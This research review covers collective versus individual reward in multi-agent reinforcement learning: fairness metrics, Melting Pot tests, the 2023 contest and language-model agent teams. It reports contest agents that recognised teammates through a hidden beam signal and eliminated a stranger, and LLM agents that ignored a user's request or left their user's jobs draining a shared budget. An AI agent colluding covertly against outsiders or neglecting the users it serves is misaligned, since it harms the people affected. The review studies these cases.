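Papers that train a baseline on collective reward usually score it by collective return, the quantity it learned to maximize, even though its rivals learned to maximize something else. An inequity-averse agent, for example, has an incentive to keep the agents' rewards close together, which collective return does not measure. If the baseline scores higher, that may be because the measure omits what the rival was built to achieve.

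Collective return does not show which agents earned the reward. When four agents in Clean Up pick 120 apples, each may have picked 30, or two may have picked 60 each while the others cleaned the river or stood still.

### The Gini coefficient, equality and α-fairness

The Gini coefficient measures how far apart the agents' returns are. For n agents with returns r₁, …, rₙ, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ rᵢ)

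The Gini coefficient G is 0 when everyone earns the same. If m of the n agents share everything equally and the rest earn nothing, G is 1 − m/n, so a single winner among four agents gives 0.75. Many papers instead report the equality score E = 1 − G. As long as no return is negative, E cannot exceed the fraction of agents that earned anything. Jain's index, (Σ rᵢ)² / (n Σ rᵢ²), where rᵢ is agent i's return, is also 1 for equal returns and m/n when m agents share everything equally.

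All three describe only how agents divide the reward, whatever its size. Kim and Sycara therefore score groups by α-fairness, a measure from computer networking that takes in both size and division:

U = Σ rᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or Σ log rᵢ when α = 1

At α = 0, this is the total, which ranks groups in the same order as the mean. At α = 1, it ranks them by the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the returns. As α grows towards infinity, only the lowest return matters. Four invented groups show how the measures can disagree:

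| Returns of the four agents | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 0, 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 40, 40, 25, 15 | 30 | 27.8 | 15 | 0.19 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two groups have the same mean reward. The second group has the highest geometric mean, and the third has the highest minimum. The third and fourth groups have the same Gini coefficient, although agents in the fourth earned almost nothing.

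None of these measures takes account of who did the work. Two agents can earn the same while only one of them cleans.

### High totals that leave someone with nothing

An appendix to *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) contains an early warning about collective reward. The researchers trained groups of five agents, each on its own reward plus η times the sum of the others' rewards. They searched values of η from 0 to 2, where 1 is full collective reward, and 0.85 worked best in both Clean Up and Harvest. As they expected, these agents earned higher total rewards. But the search found no solution to Clean Up that both scored more than 20 points and left every agent with a return above 0.

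Twenty points is a low threshold, since ordinary self-interested agents in the same paper finished at 89. The result comes from a search, so it does not prove that good totals in Clean Up require an agent to go unrewarded. It also does not show whether the unrewarded agents were cleaning full-time, which would help the group, or were lazy agents. Agents in this version can also fine one another, so an agent with a return below zero may still have picked apples.

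In some Harvest runs, Jaques and colleagues found that one agent never learned to pick apples, and the group's total reward rose because fewer agents were stripping the orchard. They called this solution spurious and dropped such runs from their main results. That is reasonable for testing whether five active agents can restrain themselves. It would be a poor rule for agents trained on collective reward, because an agent that stands aside may increase that reward.

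Their alternative was to keep all the runs and multiply the total by the equality score. This only partly solves the problem. With one idle agent and four equal earners, equality is 0.8, so the group still outscores five equal earners if its total is more than 25% higher.

### Collective reward against a method designed for fairness

Kim and Sycara compared collective reward with FCGrad, a method they designed to equalise returns. In FCGrad, each agent estimates its own expected return and the group's average, and computes the policy update that would raise each. If the two updates do not conflict, the agent follows a weighted mix of them. If they conflict, an agent that expects less than the average follows its own update, after removing the part that would lower the group's return. An agent that expects more than the average follows the group's update, after removing the part that would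 lower its own return.

They prove that a small enough step of this kind lowers neither value, and that the gap between the two shrinks to zero if conflicts keep recurring, though they acknowledge that conflicts may not recur in practice. The proof also covers only one agent's parameters. When all agents learn at once, a step that lowers neither one agent's own return nor the average can still lower another agent's return.

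For the experiments, they made three familiar games asymmetric:

- In Unfair Coins, 15 of every 16 coins are green, so the green agent has far more coins of its own colour to collect than the red agent.
- In Clean Up, two of the four agents start near the waste and two near the orchard.
- In Harvest, two of the four agents start near the apples and two start farther away.

They compared FCGrad with six baselines, all built on IPPO and averaged over four seeds. Two used plain collective and plain individual reward, and a third used inequity aversion. The other three combined individual and collective updates by different rules. "Weighted" is FCGrad without its handling of conflicts, PCGrad removes the conflicting part from both updates and averages them, and AgA is the altruistic gradient adjustment of Li and colleagues. The table gives the Gini coefficient of each group's returns, so lower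 values mean more equal returns:

| Method | Unfair Coins | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective reward | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Individual reward | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Weighted | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| PCGrad | 0.039 | 0.469 | 0.101 |
| AgA | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Clean Up, collective reward and FCGrad earned about the same mean return, but FCGrad had a higher geometric mean and minimum. Under collective reward, one agent picked most of the apples and another mainly cleaned. The two methods would have looked about equal if only collective return had been reported.

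The weighted mix alone, without FCGrad's rule for conflicts, lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.558 to 0.266, about 87% of the full reduction. In this game, letting agents keep some interest in their own reward seems to have mattered more for equality than how they resolved conflicts.

The inequality in Unfair Coins follows almost entirely from the objective. If each agent takes only coins of its own colour, which maximises the total, green earns 15/16 of a point per coin and red 1/16. That gives a Gini coefficient of 0.44, close to the 0.474 that Kim and Sycara measured. To equalise returns, green has to let red take some green coins, and each one gives red 1 point and takes 2 from green. If the agents collect coins at the same pace, returns become equal when red takes about 23% of the green coins. Each agent then earns 0.28 per coin, and the total is 44% lower. Because equalising returns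 lowers the total so much, agents that maximise the total should behave very differently from agents that maximise the minimum.

Individual reward in this game gave a Gini coefficient of 0.509. The coefficient cannot exceed 0.5 for two agents with non-negative returns, so some returns must have been negative, which is possible because agents are penalized for losing a coin. The usual bounds of the Gini coefficient and the formula for the geometric mean are unreliable when returns can be negative.

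FCGrad had the highest mean, geometric mean and minimum reward in Harvest. Its mean was higher even than that of collective reward, which is meant to maximize it. But FCGrad did not divide rewards the most equally. Inequity aversion had a lower Gini coefficient (0.087 against 0.093), and both inequity aversion (0.973) and PCGrad (0.965) scored above FCGrad (0.959) on Jain's index. The inequity-averse agents had learned little and shared a small harvest evenly. Agents trained on individual reward also harvested less than agents trained on collective reward but divided it more equally. Kim and Sycara give no spread across seeds for these fairness scores, so the difference in Gini coefficient between inequity aversion and FCGrad may be noise.

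### Whether gifts count as income

Kong and colleagues also report much greater equality with LASE, their method in which agents give away part of their rewards, than with group-optimal agents, which are trained on collective reward. In Clean Up with four agents, LASE scored 0.802 for equality and the group-optimal agents scored 0.496. Kong and colleagues do not specify whether the scores include gifts, but their other results make it possible to check.

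In the run described, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and received nothing from the game. With one of four agents at zero, equality based on game rewards cannot exceed 0.75. LASE's score of 0.802 must therefore include gifts, if it comes from the same run. Two of the four group-optimal agents also received nothing, which limits their score to 0.5, close to the reported 0.496. LASE could still be ahead on game rewards alone, but the margin depends on how evenly its three pickers shared the apples.

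Kim and Sycara count only rewards from the game. They argue that a gift is a signal added for training and that the cleaner never receives the reward the task defines. This is a good objection to counting gifts if the reward stands for something an agent must obtain itself. If it stands for money, a paid cleaner is better off than an unpaid one, and leaving out the payment would be misleading.

Equality can reasonably be measured on rewards before or after transfers, provided that the same rule applies to both groups. The reported comparison appears to count LASE's rewards after transfers and the group-optimal agents' rewards before them. The group-optimal agents are trained on collective reward, so they all receive the same training reward, as if they had pooled their apples and divided them equally. Counting that division as a transfer would give them an equality score of 1, higher than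 LASE's.

### Training a team on a fairer objective

A team algorithm can train on an objective other than the sum of the agents' returns. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) trained MAPPO in Clean Up with seven agents, once on the sum of their expected returns and once on the sum of the logarithms of those expected returns. The second objective is α-fairness at α = 1. If V is an agent's expected return, the slope of log V is 1/V, so an extra apple for an agent with an expected return of 2 counts 20 times as much as one for an agent with an expected return of 40.

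Agents trained on the sum collected about 40 apples per episode, with a Gini coefficient near 0.8. Only two of the seven learned to pick apples, while the others cleaned or did nothing. Agents trained on the logarithms collected about 120, and all seven earned similar amounts. Training on the logarithms therefore produced a sum about three times as large as the baseline achieved by training on the sum directly.

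That factor probably reflects learning more than the difference between the two objectives. Training lasted 300,000 steps, a thousandth of what Guo and colleagues used for Clean Up, and Xu and colleagues suggest trying stronger algorithms on the sum. The same four researchers did so in a later paper, *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026), using HAPPO and HATRPO, two team algorithms that update agents one after another so that each can take account of the changes before it. They trained both algorithms on the sum and on α-fair objectives with α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

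Against these baselines, the α-fair versions earned slightly more in Harvest and had a minimal advantage in total reward in Clean Up. Higher values of α mostly gave more equal returns in both games, so the fairness result held up better than the threefold gain in apples. The method requires positive rewards, and training became unstable for α above 1. At those values the objective depends heavily on the worst-off agent, so one agent that fails to explore can disrupt learning for the whole group.

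### What a sum assumes about reward scales

A welfare function combines several agents' returns into one number. The sum is one such function. It treats a point of reward as worth the same to every agent, which a mixed-motive game does not guarantee. Multiplying one agent's rewards by a positive number leaves its preferences unchanged, but it can change which outcome has the largest sum.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, −1, 5 and 1, suppose we multiply all of player two's rewards by k:

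| Player one | Player two | Sum | Sum at k = 1 | Sum at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 + 3k | 6 | 12 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 + 5k | 4 | 14 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 − k | 4 | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 + k | 2 | 4 |

Multiplying player two's rewards by k leaves player one's rewards unchanged, and player two still gains by defecting, because 5k is more than 3k and k is more than −k. But when k is above 2, −1 + 5k exceeds 3 + 3k, so the sum of rewards is largest when player one cooperates and player two defects. A team trained on the sum should learn this outcome. Player one then earns −1 per round, less than the 1 it would get if both defected.

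The geometric mean avoids this problem. Multiplying one player's returns by k multiplies every product by k, so the ranking stays the same. But the geometric mean needs positive payoffs, and adding a constant to every payoff can change its ranking, which never happens with the sum. If we set k = 3 and then add 100 to every payoff, mutual cooperation gives a product of 103 × 109 = 11,227, while exploiting player one gives a higher product, 99 × 115 = 11,385.

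Equality scores depend on scale too. At k = 3, two players who both cooperate earn 3 and 9, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25 even though they behave identically. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can mislead agents that learn from inequality. In its example, one of the two players in a prisoner's dilemma has a prior conviction that adds five years to every sentence. If that prisoner defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets five years and the cooperator three, so a method that compares raw rewards would treat the defector as disadvantaged.

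Demir and colleagues rescale each agent's reward to its own range, with 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best. Both prisoners then get 0.67 for mutual cooperation, and if only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Rescaling would also undo any choice of k in the example above. But it builds in the judgement that the difference between best and worst matters equally for every agent, so it hides cases where one agent has much more at stake than another.

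The choice of welfare function matters more in asymmetric games. According to *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), all impartial welfare functions lead to the same fair solution in symmetric bargaining problems, provided the agents can coordinate on it. In asymmetric problems, reasonable welfare functions can lead to different solutions. Kim and Sycara deliberately made their games asymmetric, so the gaps they found between collective reward and FCGrad are probably larger than they would be in the standard versions.

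### When only the total matters

A designer who owns all the agents can argue that none of this is a defect. If a company runs four warehouse robots and one of them always does the unrewarded work, nobody has been treated unfairly. The rewards are also in the company's own units, so there is no problem of comparing scales. Du and colleagues count maximising joint value as one of the field's two main lines of research. For such a designer, a Gini coefficient of 0.558 in Clean Up describes a division of labour, and giving up 44% of the total in Unfair Coins to equalise two robots' scores would be a waste.

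The reply is sound when the total is what the owner wants. It doesn't apply to agents that act for different people, because the person whose agent always cleans gets no share of the apples. A higher total is then better for everyone only if those who get the apples compensate the person who doesn't, and training on the sum does not make them do so after training ends.

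## Tests with unfamiliar partners

Agents that act for different people also meet agents they never trained with. Most of the scores so far are self-play returns, which agents earn with their training partners. In a social dilemma, a high self-play return shows that the agents cooperate with one another, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a partner that defects.

Two agents can earn the same return in self-play but differ in how easily an unfamiliar partner can exploit them. Suppose agents play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −1. An agent that always cooperates earns 30 with a copy of itself. So does an agent that plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Against a partner that always defects,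 the unconditional cooperator earns −10 and its partner earns 50. Tit-for-tat loses 1 in the first round and gains 1 in each of the other nine, so it earns 8 and its partner earns 14.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested agents trained on summed rewards for this weakness. In its negotiation game, two agents each bid between 0 and 5 for items that are worth 5 to one of them and 1 to the other. An agent that bids p for an item it values at v receives pv divided by the sum of the two bids, or by 5 if the sum is smaller. A cooperator bids 5 for items it values highly and 1 for the rest, while a defector always bids 5. If each agent is equally likely to be the one that values an item highly, an agent's average reward per item is:

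| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2.17 | 1.33 |
| Agent defects | 2.33 | 1.50 |

PPO agents trained on individual reward bid high for everything and earned little with each other. PPO agents trained on summed rewards earned a high return among themselves, but they kept cooperating when individual-reward agents exploited them. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, and retaliating against a defector lowers the pair's total payoff from 3.67 to 3.00.

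### The Melting Pot protocol

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a benchmark for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. Researchers can train their agents in a game by any method and for as long as they like. The agents are then tested in scenarios of the same game with a background population, a group of agents they did not meet in training. The tested agents cannot learn during the test.

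In some scenarios the tested agents are the majority, which shows whether they keep cooperating when a few background agents are present. In others they are the minority and may have to adapt to the background agents' habits. The 2021 version of Melting Pot has 21 games and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues created the background agents by rewarding particular behaviours and combining these with short scripts. For example, one background agent in Clean Up cleans only while other players are cleaning.

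The main score is the average return of the tested agents, excluding the background agents. Since returns differ greatly between scenarios, Leibo and colleagues rescale them so that the worst agent scores 0 and the best scores 1. The lowest score usually belongs to a reference agent that acts at random, and the highest to one called an exploiter. The exploiter trains on its own reward in the test scenario, so it has already practised with the background agents.

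### Collective reward in the 2021 tests

Leibo and colleagues used the benchmark to test three algorithms: A3C, a standard actor-critic method; V-MPO, which had done well on single-agent tasks; and OPRE, a method designed for several agents. They trained each one on individual reward and, except in zero-sum games, also on the average reward of all players. This was the first large test of how agents trained on collective reward perform with unfamiliar partners.

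Overall, the agents trained on collective reward did worse. The raw returns in an eight-player Stag Hunt show how much depended on the partners:

| Partners | A3C, individual | A3C, collective | OPRE, individual | OPRE, collective | V-MPO, individual | V-MPO, collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training partners | 29.8 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 41.6 | 26.8 | 25.4 |
| Mostly stag hunters | 34.2 | 20.9 | 34.1 | 16.4 | 29.8 | 18.1 |
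| Mostly hare hunters | 28.6 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 2.4 | 20.8 | 3.7 |
| Stag hunters that switch to hare once a partner hunts hare | 39.3 | 24.0 | 40.4 | 27.7 | 33.0 | 25.7 |

With their training partners, agents trained on collective reward earned about as much as those trained on individual reward, or more in the case of OPRE. Among hare hunters, they earned less than a quarter as much. The pattern was the same in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. A3C agents trained on individual reward earned 10.8 in training and 8.3 in one of the test scenarios, while those trained on collective reward earned 10.2 and 1.9. Leibo and colleagues explain that the collective-reward agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

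That explanation fits the hare hunters but not the stag hunters, who cooperate. Among stag hunters, agents trained on collective reward earned about half to three fifths as much as agents trained on individual reward. The collectively rewarded agents may have sought out partners less actively because, in training, they also received reward from encounters between other players.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ranking reversed between training and testing. A3C agents trained on individual reward earned 7.1 in training, while those trained on collective reward earned 20.0. Across the six test scenarios, the individual-reward agents averaged 23.7 and the collective-reward agents 7.8. Choosing agents by self-play scores alone would therefore have favored the ones that did worse with unfamiliar partners.

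Clean Up was the main exception. All three groups trained on individual reward earned nothing with their training partners, while the groups trained on collective reward earned 37, 73 and 189. Leibo and colleagues conclude that only the groups trained on collective reward learned to do significantly better than random play. This is clearest when the tested agents have to clean the river themselves. But in one scenario, OPRE agents trained on individual reward earned 134, compared with 42 for random agents, presumably because the background agents kept the river clean.

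Agents trained on collective reward also tended to help their partners. In scenarios where background agents made up at least half the group, they earned more on average with these agents than with agents trained on individual reward. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, which the agents trained on collective reward had not learned to play well.

The main score leaves out this benefit, so an agent that keeps cooperating with a defector may score badly even while maximising the reward it trained on. An owner can use the score to predict how well an agent will do for itself among strangers, but a low score does not mean that the agent failed to learn its training objective.

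### Melting Pot 2.0

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the benchmark to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios, and trained each algorithm three times per game instead of once. Agents trained on collective reward again did worse overall, but they did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, where they had done badly in 2021, as well as in Clean Up and two versions of Commons Harvest.

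Agapiou and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but they had changed the scenarios, the training setup and parts of the algorithms, any of which could be responsible. A3C, renamed ACB, rose from last to first among the three algorithms, and they suspect this was because they added a layer that rescales rewards. If a change like this can reorder the algorithms, the single training runs from 2021 are weak evidence of how much training on collective reward hurts an agent's performance with unfamiliar partners.

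Studies of the same game can disagree about whether training on collective reward helps. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* reports results on the Melting Pot 2.0 scenarios for Commons Harvest: Open. PPO scored 0.94 when trained on individual reward and 0.39 when trained on summed rewards, while the paper's own method scored 1.63. Each figure comes from the best of ten training runs. Agapiou and colleagues, using other algorithms, had found that collective reward helped in this game.

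The rescaled scores can also mislead. In Coins, random agents lose so much reward that every algorithm looks good by comparison, although none learned to cooperate. The exploiter can be a poor upper reference because it maximises its own reward even where the group has to cooperate. In one 2021 scenario of Commons Harvest: Open, the exploiter earned 16.1, while V-MPO trained on collective reward earned 24.5.

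### The 2023 contest

In 2023, a public contest invited teams to train agents for four Melting Pot games: Clean Up, a Prisoner's Dilemma, Territory: Rooms (players claim and defend walls), and Allelopathic Harvest (players must agree on which berries to plant). Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 8 of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier baseline across 51 new scenarios. The winning team wrote its agents' rules by hand.

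High scores often coincided with low returns for the background agents. In one recorded episode of Territory: Rooms, two agents from the same team eliminated the only stranger and then divided the territory between them. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the winning team's agents identified each other in this game by firing a beam in a fixed pattern, and treated any neighbour that did not do the same as an opponent.

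This cooperation depends on the partner but benefits only the team's own agents. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have used several measures of social welfare and ranked teams separately in each game. They planned to apply these lessons in a later contest for language-model agents, built on the Concordia platform.

One of the top six teams used VDN, trained on the sum of its agents' rewards. The team found that training without competitors led to poor behaviour in Clean Up and Allelopathic Harvest, so it added players that only collected food, and it reports that this improved its agents' performance. A team algorithm can thus learn to handle selfish partners if it trains with them. However, the entry also relied on hand-written strategies, so its score does not isolate VDN's contribution.

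Another team trained its Prisoner's Dilemma agents to cooperate with everyone by rewarding them only for mutual cooperation. The team would have preferred agents that cooperated with teammates and defected against strangers, but its agents could not tell the two apart. In the team's tests, unconditional cooperation generally scored better than unconditional defection. How much an agent loses by being exploitable therefore depends on how many of its partners defect, and an agent that meets enough cooperators can still outscore one that always defects.

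Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest to find out what the high scores measured. They used labels for the social abilities each scenario requires, such as reciprocity or following a convention. A statistical model estimated the probability that each entry had each ability, and the entry's expected performance when an ability was not required.

The top entries stood out most in scenarios that did not require these abilities, while some lower-scoring entries showed more reciprocity and convention following. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading teams may have specialised in situations where cooperation brought no advantage. The evidence for this is limited because some labels applied to only a few scenarios and others always occurred together. The model also did not account for differences between the four games, so an entry that was strong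 in one game could appear to do well without social abilities.

### One defector among cooperators

Melting Pot's background agents are trained in many ways, so it is hard to trace a poor score to one cause. Guo and colleagues use a more controlled test for their Schelling diagrams, mixing only agents trained on collective reward and agents trained on individual reward. Each diagram shows the average return of each type over 30 episodes.

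In Harvest: Open, a single defector did severe harm. Agents trained on collective reward leave several apples in each patch, but the defector takes them all. As apples become scarcer, the cooperators hold back even more, although their restraint no longer protects the patch.

In Harvest: Closed, it took more than one defector to do comparable harm. A lone defector that strips one of the two rooms has to find the entrance to the other, where the remaining agents can keep harvesting in the meantime. Agents trained with the same reward can therefore be more or less vulnerable depending on the map.

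The lone defector does not necessarily gain from the harm it causes. In Guo and colleagues' diagrams for both games, an agent earns more by cooperating when all the others cooperate. Willis and colleagues found the opposite in a similar test in Commons Harvest, but they used a different map, and their cooperators had kept part of their own reward. Both studies used fixed policies, so the results show what happens before any agent adapts to its new partners.

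### When there are several ways to cooperate

Strangers can fail to cooperate even if none of them defects. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, 2021) studies games with several cooperative outcomes that players rank differently. In its version of Bach or Stravinsky, two players choose between two concerts. They earn 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 and 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Choosing Bach gives the higher total, but choosing Stravinsky divides the payoff equally.

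The researchers first trained pairs with LOLA, an algorithm in which each agent accounts for how its behaviour affects what the other learns. Pairs that had trained together earned 2.69 and 1.34 on average. When agents from different training runs were paired, the averages fell to 1.30 and 0.70. Each run had settled on its own way of cooperating, and many of these were incompatible.

A second algorithm lets the researcher choose what counts as cooperation. Each agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen group objective and another that punishes a partner for departing from it. Stastny and colleagues trained some agents on the sum of the rewards and others on an objective that penalises inequality:

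| Pair | Player one | Player two |
|---|---|---|
| Trained together on the sum | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Trained separately, both on the sum | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Trained separately, both on the equality objective | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Trained separately, one on each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agents trained separately did well if their developers had chosen the same objective. If one developer had chosen to maximise the sum of payoffs and the other to make payoffs equal, the agents earned nothing, although neither could gain from the mismatch. The problem did not arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both objectives favour mutual cooperation, so tests in such games cannot reveal it.

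*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, found that in an asymmetric version of Coins, the punishing algorithm sometimes mistook a partner with a different idea of fairness for a defector and retaliated. The paper's remedy is to give each agent a set of acceptable objectives. If an agent recognises that its partner is following a different objective, it picks again from its own set instead of punishing. In Bach or Stravinsky, this method failed only when the two agents' sets had no objectives in common.

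However, flexible agents are easier to exploit. In the earlier draft's version of this idea, two agents that accept both objectives choose one at random and earn 3 and 1.5 on average. If player one insists on maximizing the sum, it gets 4 and player two gets 1. If player two insists on equality, both get 2. Each player therefore gains by insisting while the other stays flexible, but if both insist, they get nothing.

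### Division of labour and closed teams

One objection to Melting Pot is that it penalises teams for dividing up their work. Leibo and colleagues say the penalty is deliberate. They fill each of the tested agents' places by drawing a trained policy at random, with repeats allowed. Suppose seven agents have learned to play Clean Up with two cleaners and five pickers. If all seven places are filled this way, the group has exactly two cleaners only about 32% of the time, and about one group in ten has no cleaners.

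Melting Pot also includes a test without strangers, in which every player uses a copy of the same policy. In Clean Up, the return of V-MPO agents trained on collective reward fell from 189 to 14 in this test. Agents that specialise as part of a successful division of labour can therefore score badly even with no defector to exploit them.

Specialisation does not explain all of the poor results. In the Stag Hunt, the same test reduced the return of A3C agents trained on collective reward from 26.0 to 19.1, but they earned only 6.6 among hare hunters. Agents can also still divide labour in Melting Pot. In Clean Up, the winning contest team's agents lined up along a wall, and at step 35 the two closest to the water became cleaners. They could switch to picking apples if enough other players were already in the river.

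A more fundamental objection is that some agents never encounter unfamiliar partners. A company that trains all its warehouse robots together and runs them in a closed building can assign each one a fixed job. Self-play return is then the right score, and it does not matter that the robots would keep cooperating with a defector. The company only has to ensure that the team still works when a robot breaks down or needs replacing.

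Leibo and colleagues considered a different case, a manufacturer of self-driving cars that have to share the road with human drivers and competitors' cars. The manufacturer does not know whether its own cars will be a small minority or the majority. It cannot give each car a fixed role in a team, and it could not predict from a high self-play return how the cars will behave in traffic.

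## Language-model agents with one shared objective or separate ones

Like cars on a public road, software agents built on language models can act for different owners, and they increasingly share code repositories, calendars and budgets. Developers can set such an agent's objective by training the model on a reward, as in the games above, or by leaving the model unchanged and telling it whom to work for. An agent told to finish one researcher's jobs has a separate objective, while an agent told to do its best for four researchers has a shared one, even if both run on the same model.

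### Training an organisation on one reward

At the company General Reasoning, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model to work as a small organisation. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, which are copies of the same model with different role descriptions. They share files and a message board. The model, Avalon-M1-Mini, trained in 147 environments, including software, science and finance tasks, under a time limit that makes parallel work worthwhile. For most tasks, the training signal works as follows:

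1. Sixteen organisations attempt the same task.
2. The algorithm adds up all the rewards that an organisation's agents earn.
3. It compares this total with the average of the sixteen.
4. If the total is above average, everything that every agent in the organisation wrote becomes more likely. If it is below average, all of it becomes less likely.

The signal contains no estimate of what each agent contributed, so a specialist that posted a wrong answer in a successful run gets the same reinforcement as the one that corrected it. Zarov and colleagues dealt with the noise from this credit assignment problem mainly by using large batches, which grew from 200 groups of runs per update to as many as 900. They don't know whether this would still work with hundreds of agents. The copies can still specialise because their role descriptions give them different inputs.

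Over 200 training steps, the mean score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, averaged over single agents and organisations of three sizes. A flat collective reward was therefore enough for learning, though nobody tested whether assigning credit to each agent would have improved the scores further.

After training, Zarov and colleagues compared an organisation of up to eight specialists with a single agent running the same model. The organisation scored higher on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and averaged 3.6 points higher across all 16. Because the organisation also used far more computation, they added two controls. In the first, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as much as the whole organisation. In the second, eight agents worked without communicating, and the model then picked one of their answers.

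| Benchmark | One agent | Organisation | One agent, same amount of output | Eight independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Finding facts by search | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

Where the organisation beat the ordinary single agent, the longer-working agent achieved about four fifths of the same gain. The independent agents came within a point of the organisation on average. The organisation's clearest advantage was speed. It took about a third as long as the longer-working agent and a little over half as long as the independent agents.

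None of these comparisons varies the reward. The system assigns rewards to individual agents' actions, so in some environments Zarov and colleagues could have trained each agent on its own rewards instead of the total, but they did not. They also lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks, so they can't separate the effect of the collective reward from that of more training.

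### Conflicting payoffs after collective training

Agents in an organisation had no conflicting interests during training, but Zarov and colleagues tested the model on games with such conflicts, using versions saved at different points in training.

In a public goods game, agents contributed about half of their endowment at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half at the end. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. In a Stag Hunt, six of eight agents had to hunt stag to succeed, while hunting hare guaranteed a payoff of 4. The share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56% during training. The agents' written reasoning referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but it did not become more selfish.

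Agents trained on collective reward in Melting Pot tended to keep cooperating even with defectors, but Avalon-M1-Mini became more cautious. This is possibly because a language model reads the rules of a new game, including its own payoff, and can pursue that payoff regardless of the reward it was trained on. However, the decline can't be attributed to collective reward, because no version of the model was trained on individual reward for comparison.

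### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

Changing whom an agent works for requires no training, so the model can stay exactly the same. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a coordinator, a single agent serving every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. They used five models and 77 scenarios in four settings:

- Researchers share a budget of computation for overnight jobs.
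- Programmers share the machines that test their code before a release deadline.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Friends share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip.

In one budget scenario, four researchers had jobs that needed 288 million tokens (the units of text a model produces) but a shared budget of only 100 million. Nadia's jobs would produce evidence for a launch review on Monday, while Rosa's could wait until Friday. The researchers' goals compete, but a sensible compromise is available.

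The table compares coordinators with teams whose agents could message one another. In the first two rows, the score is a percentage of the best possible result. For the clinic, it is the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Claude Opus 5, coordinator | Claude Opus 5, team | Claude Sonnet 5, coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5, team |
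|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, each scenario had one user with an explicit request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the team did.

Besides having a different objective from the team, the coordinator is a single agent and receives all the requests at once. Nadia's agent has to ask Rosa's agent whether Rosa's jobs can wait, while the coordinator reads this in its opening message. The central controller that Yang and colleagues trained on joint reward also combined a shared objective with central control.

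Several results suggest that information accounts for much of the gap between the team and the coordinator. In half of the clinic scenarios, the patient revealed the facts that made a case urgent over several calls, and in the other half, in a single call. With GPT-5.6-sol, the team trailed the coordinator by 36 points when the facts came over several calls and by 4 when they came in one, although each agent still served one patient. With Opus 5, the gap barely changed (14 points versus 12). Its agents often had all the facts but still booked a later day rather than displace a routine appointment.

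In the shared orders, other agents had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent paid before receiving it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule.

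The computing budget produced a different failure. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents took some action on the jobs, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. All the jobs start automatically, so an agent that does nothing leaves its user's jobs drawing on the budget. The result looks like free riding, but the scores aren't enough to tell whether the agent was protecting its user's share or had left the problem to others.

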